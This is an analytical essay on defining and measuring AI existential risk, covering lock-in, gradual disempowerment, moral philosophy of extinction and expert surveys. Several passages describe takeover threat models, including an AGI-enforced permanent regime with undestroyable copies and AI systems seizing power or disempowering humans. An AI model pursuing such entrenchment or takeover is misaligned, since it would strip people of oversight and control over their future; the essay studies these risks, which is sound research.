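Lock-in means a state of affairs, such as a tyranny, that can no longer be changed. Every past tyranny has been open to change because rulers die, their successors want different things, subordinates rebel and foreign armies invade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AGI could remove all these obstacles to permanent rule.

Suppose one government, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It would put this AGI in charge of an army and police made up of AI systems and robots. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places so nobody could destroy them all. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, officials or machines could reload the original AGI to check that later versions still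 had the same goal. Forethought compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

The ruler might not die either. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality closely and filling the government, police and army with copies. With enough control over technology, a regime could also design its future citizens to approve of it, so it would need little surveillance or terror. Such a government might kill very few people and face few complaints.

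All this depends on people being able to give an AI a goal and keep that goal fixed for thousands of years, which nobody knows how to do. If the attempt failed, the regime might fall, or its AI systems might take power from it. Sceptics also doubt that any group could hold power steadily for so long, since institutions have always changed or decayed. Forethought replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. This answers the historical objection well, but it gives no reason to expect institutions to stop changing soon.

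Lock-in is hard to define precisely. If it meant that change was impossible, it would exclude the tyranny of an immortal dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This kind of lock-in can be good, as with a constitution that protected everyone's freedom forever, so it is not always an existential catastrophe.

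People might also lock in something terrible without meaning to. Ord's examples include a world that adopts a single fundamentalist religion forever and a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice. Most people in such a world might be content with it, and deaths need not rise.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the handover scenario, people pass decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent.

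They argue that institutions serve people partly because citizens can vote and consumers can shop elsewhere, and partly because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to keep people content. Culture could also come to serve people less well, as AI produces more of what they read and watch and learns to exploit their weaknesses. A state run largely by AI might be very efficient and have no real need for public participation. These losses would reinforce each other, since people who have lost economic power are less able to defend their political power.

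No particular day or decision marks a slow loss of control. It therefore fits badly with Ord's use of "catastrophe", which he says is the usual sense of a single decisive event. A definition that covers processes as well as events can include it, but someone still has to judge when the loss has become permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki usefully separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. People who delegate decisions may keep the power to take them back, while a parliament might keep all its formal powers after losing any realistic way to use them. Even with a good measure of influence, researchers would still have to decide whose influence counts and over which decisions.

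*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Most people already have almost no influence over central banks or shipping routes, and few would say this destroys their potential.

#### Would people let it happen?

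Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so their society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He expects the most consequential disruptions to come partly from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

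This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make the future safe. A serious conflict over AI could restore human control or become a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Such a war would be a catastrophe by any definition, even if the process that led to it began without deaths.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives other reasons for scepticism. It estimates the danger at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and suggests that society could deal with the problems as they emerge. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might govern better and even give people more effective control over their situation.

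The last point depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If government systems serve the state in general, officials may approve decisions that no human really makes. If they serve one person, such as a president, the result could be a dictatorship like the one Forethought describes. An AI that reliably served the public as a whole would avoid both problems, but someone would have to build it and keep it serving the public.

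People who expect society to cope often name an institution that will protect everyone, such as a state that redistributes income if people lose their jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, one of the paper's co-authors compares this to a shell game, because the burden of preserving human influence keeps moving to whichever part of society is not under discussion. Redistribution works as an answer only if people without economic power can still control the state. The shell-game objection therefore defeats arguments that consider the economy alone, but it doesn't settle whether people could correct the problem in time. That question is largely empirical, and with so little evidence, a tenfold difference in estimates is unsurprising.

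### Moderate harms that add up

The handover need not involve any collapse, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow process that ends in one. In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

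The two types differ in how the damage spreads. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligence has access to all the important infrastructure and pushes everything towards its own goal. In an accumulative one, many AI systems each affect part of society. Their effects start locally, spread from one area to another and make each other worse. No single system needs to be especially powerful or have a harmful goal.

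Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and opaque financial products have made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets and set off riots, distrust prevents an effective response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have restored the power and recovered.

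She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse could be global but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic. To establish that the 2035 collapse is existential, she would need to show that the survivors could never rebuild. Rodriguez's work suggests that preventing recovery would take more than blackouts, riots and lost trust.

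Jedlička's criticism applies here too, since all the feedback loops Kasirzadeh describes make things worse. She accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and proposes testing it with computer simulations of how the risks interact. Until someone runs those simulations, the scenario is better evidence for a route to catastrophe than to permanent loss.

The scenario also makes it harder to decide which disasters count as AI-related, because Kasirzadeh's definition allows the final shock to be unrelated to AI. Deciding which disasters count was already a problem in LEAP.

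### How the categories overlap

Grey and Segerie put existential risk one step above catastrophic risk, which in their scheme begins when a harm affects about 10% of humanity. Many people picture the terms this way, as a ladder with extinction at the top. They then expect the probabilities to follow the same order:

P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe)

The table below compares the cases. As in LEAP and the 2022 tournament, "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

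| Outcome | Catastrophe? | Extinction? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% die and the survivors rebuild a free society | Yes | No | No |
| 90% die and civilisation never recovers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone dies within five years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent tyranny with few deaths | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Only if permanent |
| Accumulated harms end in collapse | Depends on the death toll | No | Only if permanent |
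| Humanity dies out over many centuries | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of early human extinction, as long as early extinction always counts as existential. Some people deny that it does if worthwhile AI successors take our place. The probability of existential catastrophe can also be higher than the probability of a catastrophe defined by mass death, because a tyranny or a loss of control can be existential without mass death.

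Extinction can also happen without a catastrophe in this sense. If AI caused the population to shrink by 1% a year, it would fall by less than 5% in any five-year period, never reaching the 10% threshold. Yet it would fall from 8.2 billion to 5,000 in about 1,400 years. Such a slow decline wouldn't affect questions about extinction by 2100, but it could become impossible to stop before then. In that case, an existential catastrophe would already have happened by 2100, even though the population would still be nearly half its current size and the decline wouldn't count under either of the tournament's AI questions.

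### Two routes to permanent loss

The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki in the first section covers permanent losses with and without mass death. Writing out its last term shows what a forecaster has to estimate:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential, given a catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(existential, given no catastrophe)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. She thinks that 25% of such catastrophes would kill everyone, and that civilisation would never recover in 4% of those with survivors. The chance of permanent loss after a catastrophe is then 25% + (75% × 4%), or 28%. She also thinks that if there is no catastrophe, there is a 10% chance of permanent tyranny or disempowerment. Her existential risk is:

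(10% × 28%) + (90% × 10%) = 2.8% + 9% = 11.8%

Her estimate of existential risk, 28%, is higher than her probabilities of extinction (2.5%) and catastrophe (10%). The calculation leaves out Belfield's concern that survivors might rebuild under a permanent tyranny. If she thought that likely, she would have to raise her estimate.

The split also affects which measures look most useful. If better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks halved the chance of a catastrophe, her existential risk would fall only from 11.8% to 10.9%. If stronger safeguards against tyranny and loss of control halved the other danger, it would fall to 7.3%. A forecaster with the same total who expected most permanent losses to come through mass death would reach the opposite conclusion.

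## Whether permanent loss deserves a category of its own

Existential catastrophes deserve a separate category only if permanence makes a loss much worse. The best-known argument that it does is a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the step from peace to the 99% war is worse than the further step to extinction, but he thought the step to extinction was far worse.

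A count of deaths weighs against Parfit's view. With 8.2 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and extinction would add only 82 million more. Parfit based his view on the length of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

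He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count all the happiness that extinction prevents as a loss. Other people see little value in total happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the greatest achievements, which probably lie ahead.

Both groups rely on the same three premises, all of which are open to doubt: that the far future matters morally, that there could be a great deal of it, and that the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild.

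### Do people who never exist count?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would prevent future people from being born, but someone who is never born can't be harmed. On this view, the step to extinction adds little beyond the last 82 million deaths, and an existential catastrophe of this kind is just a disaster with a very high death toll.

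Parfit's main argument against such views is that our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a country adopts a risky nuclear energy policy, and an accident kills thousands of people centuries later. By then the policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for nobody, yet choosing it still seems wrong.

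The same reasoning applies to a permanent tyranny. After a few generations, nobody born under it would have existed otherwise. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that a tyranny lasting ten thousand years would be little worse than one lasting a hundred, provided its subjects' lives were worth living, and few people who worry about lock-in would accept that.

Parfit had no complete theory to put in its place. A theory that adds up happiness implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted he had not found a principle that avoids it and still explains what is wrong with the energy policy. His argument is therefore strong evidence that the fate of future people matters, but weaker evidence that the world gets better with every happy person added to it. The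 utilitarian case against extinction depends on that stronger claim, while the case based on science, art and justice does not.

### A dangerous future is worth less

People who think existential risk is very high usually take this as a reason to make it a priority. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that it is closer to a reason against. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

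v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 centuries like ours, compared with only four if the risk is 20%. At 20%, humanity could still last a billion years, but its chance of lasting even 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

Suppose people halve this century's risk from 20% to 10% and leave later risks unchanged. They gain 10 percentage points of survival, and surviving is worth five centuries (this one plus the four expected after it), so they gain half a century of value. Halving the risk from 2% to 1% adds only one percentage point, but survival is now worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Halving the risk is therefore worth the same in both cases, and each percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, because other dangers will probably bring the same loss soon anyway.

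Thorstad uses his model to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it also applies to Parfit's comparison. Suppose the 99% war wipes out all the value of one century, after which civilisation recovers fully. If existential risk is 20% a century, the war destroys 0.8 centuries of expected value and extinction destroys a further 3.2. Parfit's ranking still holds, but the further loss is only four times the loss from the war, instead of millions of times. The ranking would reverse if recovery took more than about three centuries. At a risk of 0.1% a century, recovery would have to take almost 70,000 years to reverse it.

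The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. Thorstad accepts that this could justify the astronomical value, but only if the period is short and the world afterwards is extremely safe. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if risk eventually falls to 0.01% a century. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, three if it lasts twenty, and a tenth of one if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying, who should do all they can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but should probably enjoy the time they have if it lasts a year.

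Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Pessimists blame new technology for today's risk, and technology will keep getting more powerful. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies have more to lose and so spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. The model also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, which they haven't done so far.

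He explicitly leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is a large omission for AI risk. Many people who fear superintelligence expect most of the danger to fall in the few years around its arrival, so they already believe in a very short time of perils. But an authority strong enough to end all other existential risks could also be a tyranny that nobody can remove.

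### If recovery is doubtful

Thorstad doesn't dispute Parfit's assumption about recovery. In a guest post on his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he writes that after a 99% loss civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". Luisa Rodriguez's work, described in the previous section, also supports this assumption, though it supports survival more strongly than rebuilding.

Parfit ranks the step from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction as a greater loss than the step from peace to that war. When the future matters far more than the immediate deaths, this ranking holds only if the survivors are more likely than not to rebuild. Suppose the future is worth 100. If the survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the war reduces its expected value by 10, and killing the survivors reduces it by another 90. If they have a 40% chance, the reductions are 60 and 40.

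People who are pessimistic about recovery still have reason to care whether a loss is permanent. Under Greaves's formula with a 50% threshold, a war that leaves a 40% chance of recovery is already an existential catastrophe. Doubts about recovery therefore put more disasters into the category, but they give no reason to abolish it.

### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Nick Bostrom based a rule for action, "maxipok", on the importance of permanent loss. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, not a complete ethics. He had earlier made a stronger claim for utilitarians of a certain kind, writing that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

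Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who share his concern for the distant future. William MacAskill developed part of the argument in 2025 in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which describes how AGI could make a regime permanent. In January 2026, he and Guive Assadi criticized the rule directly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a world where terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but would also lock in some authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% worse.

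If the future without the world government is worth 100 if humanity survives, its expected value is 99% × 100, or 99. With the government, it is 100% × 95, or 95. Bostrom's rule still favors the government, because the rule depends only on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

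The rule would be safe if futures were either very good or very bad, with no middling losses like that 5%. One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good society might eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded. Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling, and a happy and free world of a hundred billion people would be near it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

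A defender of the rule could also argue that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They also point out that if the effects of even global tyrannies fade over time, the rule should be only to keep civilisation alive. That rule would give no reason to prevent an AI takeover, even one that killed all humans, as long as the AI systems carried on a civilisation of their own.

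These criticisms undermine the requirement that an existential catastrophe destroy *most* of humanity's potential, because a certain and permanent loss of 5% can outweigh a 1% chance of losing everything. They don't make permanence less important. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised a more practical difficulty. People who agree that AI is an existential risk disagree about whether to slow its development or to continue and solve the safety problems before someone less careful builds advanced AI. They can't use Bostrom's rule to determine which approach raises the chance of an OK outcome.

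### How ordinary people compare the outcomes

Parfit's guess about most people was correct. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

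In the main British sample of 1,251 people, each participant saw one of five versions. Only 50 of the 213 people who answered the second question about the basic version, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad. The other versions were designed to find out why:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
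| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the increases among the public and students were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The share rises when the scenario involves sterility or zebras, which both make the immediate human suffering less vivid. It also rises when participants are reminded of the future, and most when they are told the future will be wonderful.

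The reminder is weaker evidence than it looks because it nearly stated Parfit's argument, telling participants that survivors could recover and that extinction would leave "no future for humanity". Some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Even so, half the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more. The utopian version described a future without war, crime or sadness, which is far better than most people expect. In a separate US sample of 183, the average participant thought that if humanity survived, the future would be only slightly better than the present.

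In the last column, people who work on existential risk judge the basic version very differently from everyone else, though the column has only 28 answers for it. An expert who speaks of "existential risk" may therefore assume a moral ranking that three-quarters of the audience doesn't share.

A later study suggests that this is hard to change. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of a US sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another US sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people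 who had first considered a threat to a city of one million. Neither that exercise nor 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes changed people's willingness to put extinction ahead of other issues.

### The case for ignoring the distinction

Governments may not need to decide whether permanent loss deserves its own category. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify spending much more on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider a ten-year US programme that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade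 by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the programme would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The calculation excludes benefits to people in other countries.

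The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but nobody has measured either. With their other assumptions unchanged, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the 0.1-point estimate leaves little room for error.

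Shulman and Thornley also think that appeals to the distant future have unacceptable implications. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would reject any government that tried. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. This is plausible where the same precautions protect against both existential and smaller catastrophes. For example, a system that detects an engineered virus early is useful whether the virus would have killed a million people or everyone.

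The overlap is incomplete, though. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a small group could survive a disaster and help rebuild civilisation. It would do little for most people alive today, so its value depends almost entirely on preventing permanent loss. They think governments should fund such refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

The distinction can also change how dangers compare. Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. Someone who wants to prevent permanent loss would therefore treat AI as a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, who count mass deaths, use 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war, which makes AI only twice as dangerous.

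They treat Ord's 10% as the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people, but his figure also covers outcomes like the handover. A method that values safety by the deaths it prevents would assign no benefit to stopping those outcomes. Cost-benefit analysis could include them if economists found out what people would pay to keep control of their future, but this calculation doesn't.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

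Another objection to the category is that talk of existential risk may draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in the US and the UK. They showed participants different portrayals of AI's risks and then measured how worried they were. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just seen dramatic warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the experiments had 10,800 participants, who consistently ranked present threats above existential ones.

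With a sample this large, the experiments should have detected any sizeable distraction effect, so they are good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget, so one concern can displace another even if everyone worries about both.

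Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think people respond less to extinction partly because they are reluctant to think about death and partly because the subject doesn't connect with their own lives. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a warning that doesn't concern people is also unlikely to distract them.

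## Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment in one question

Questions that count deaths leave out losses like the handover. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has tried to include them by asking AI researchers about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines the following January presented this as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also covered permanent disempowerment.

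### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, led the first survey in 2016. Her team invited everyone who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022 they invited a random selection of about half the researchers from the same two conferences, because another team was surveying the rest. In 2023 they expanded to six conferences and journals and invited every author whose email address they could find.

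In the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, told researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The later surveys repeated the question. These are the results for the worst outcome:

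| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

Respondents disagreed more than the steady median suggests. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a 0% chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%. Only about a quarter gave an answer in between, where the median fell. The median has also differed between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2%, rather than 5%, for a similar question asked in 2019.

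AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. That month, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting question about the results, extended its deadline to allow more time for their release. The newest available answers therefore date from October 2023.

### Three versions of the question

"Extremely bad" could include disasters well short of extinction. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, writes that the phrase seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two more explicit questions that year and a third in 2023. Each asked for the probability that a stated cause would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report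 these answers for 2023:

| Stated cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version, which kept the survey short and let the team check whether the wording affected the answers. In total, 95% of respondents answered one of the versions, although some readers took the small number of answers to each as a sign that most people had skipped the question.

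Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The two means differ by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps most respondents think that if AI destroys humanity's prospects, it will do so within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

News about AI also made little difference to the answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers moved their forecast of when machines will outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean answer to the general version of the combined question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%.

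### What the combined wording covers and what it hides

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5% chance that AI causes extinction and a 6% chance of something like the handover. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, this person would have given 0.5% for extinction, and the tournament would not have recorded the other 6%. AI Impacts' question covers both outcomes, so the same person would answer 6.5%. This makes it a better measure of existential risk than any question based on a death threshold.

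It is still incomplete. If a dictator used AI to rule forever, nearly everyone would lose their power, but a human would remain in charge, so it is unclear whether the human *species* would have been disempowered. A collapse that left a few million farmers who never rebuilt would also be permanent, but few people would call it disempowerment. Respondents must also make a value judgement about what "similarly" covers. Someone who expects people to live well under AI rule may not think this is as severe as extinction, and so may leave it out.

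Because the question combines the two outcomes, nobody can work out from the answers how likely respondents think extinction is. A person who answers 5% may be thinking entirely of extinction or hardly of it at all. Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total, since a few respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other things. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if the two outcomes make people think of different causes.

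Her evidence is anecdotal, and the published numbers are inconclusive. Grace and colleagues point out that the combined question and the "extremely bad" question have similar medians, and suggest that people who answered "extremely bad" mostly had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. But the mean answer was about 16.5% across the three versions of the combined question, compared with 9% for "extremely bad", and almost the same people answered both. If anything, the "extremely bad" question should have the higher mean, because its respondents were told to assume that vastly capable machines will exist.

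One explanation for the gap is that some respondents expect humans to lose power permanently but don't consider that extremely bad. Another is that dividing 100 points among five outcomes leaves fewer for each. If the first explanation accounts for much of the gap, much of the combined figure reflects futures that the respondents themselves don't consider extremely bad.

AI Impacts has added to the confusion over labels. The 2024 paper presents all three versions of the question under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In her 2022 post, Grace called the outcome "x-risk" when reporting the 10% median and "human extinction" when reporting the 5% median. A reader commented that the gap had at first seemed unsurprising, since existential risk is the broader category, but that the wording turned out to describe the same outcome in both questions.

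### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the question about humans failing to control AI was twice the median answer to the general question about AI advances. This is surprising because the general question covers more outcomes. If humans fail to control an AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction, but people could also cause extinction by deliberately using AI as a weapon. Nobody can consistently think the control-failure version is more likely than the general one.

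Grace called this result "weird" in 2022 and suggested that it might be an accident of who received which version. Different people answered each version, and the median was close to the boundary between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. On its page about the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggests another possible explanation, the representativeness heuristic. This is the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how well it matches a familiar picture, so that adding a detail can make it seem more likely. Humans losing control of AI is easier for most people to imagine than unspecified "future AI advances".

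Chance is a good explanation for the 2022 result, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions, but a poor one for 2023, when the samples were much larger. Given the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report for 2023, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than one time in a hundred, so the wording probably had an effect. The heuristic could be responsible, or some respondents may have misread the question by taking the loss of control as given and estimating only what would follow from it.

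The medians make this effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and that difference of about one respondent in ten is enough to double the median.

The anomaly limits how the figures can be used. Subtracting 10% from 5% to estimate how much of the danger researchers attribute to misuse rather than to loss of control gives a negative number. The anomaly also weakens Grace's argument in the FAQ that if some respondents give 5% within 100 years and others give 5% for a more specific cause, the group as a whole must put the general risk at 5% or more. That inference would hold for one consistent person, but it is less secure for groups whose answers have already broken the rule it relies on.

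### Framing and non-response

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day surpass humans at everything. The second objection is fair for the "extremely bad" question, but the three combined versions don't require that assumption.

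Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen, which is true of every version. Leaving the mechanism open is reasonable if the aim is to capture all the danger that respondents see, but it hides the same differences as a bare p(doom). Both researchers also doubt that guesses about the distant future are worth much. Grace replies that people often assume nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses can show this is false.

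Other critics think the respondents were unrepresentative. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, and researchers who share that movement's concerns might be keener to respond. Grace's team tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit partway through in protest.

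The team also checked whether the median depended on people with a special interest in the subject. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the combined questions, the same as the overall median, while those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%. This is strong evidence that the overall figure wasn't the result of committed activists' answers.

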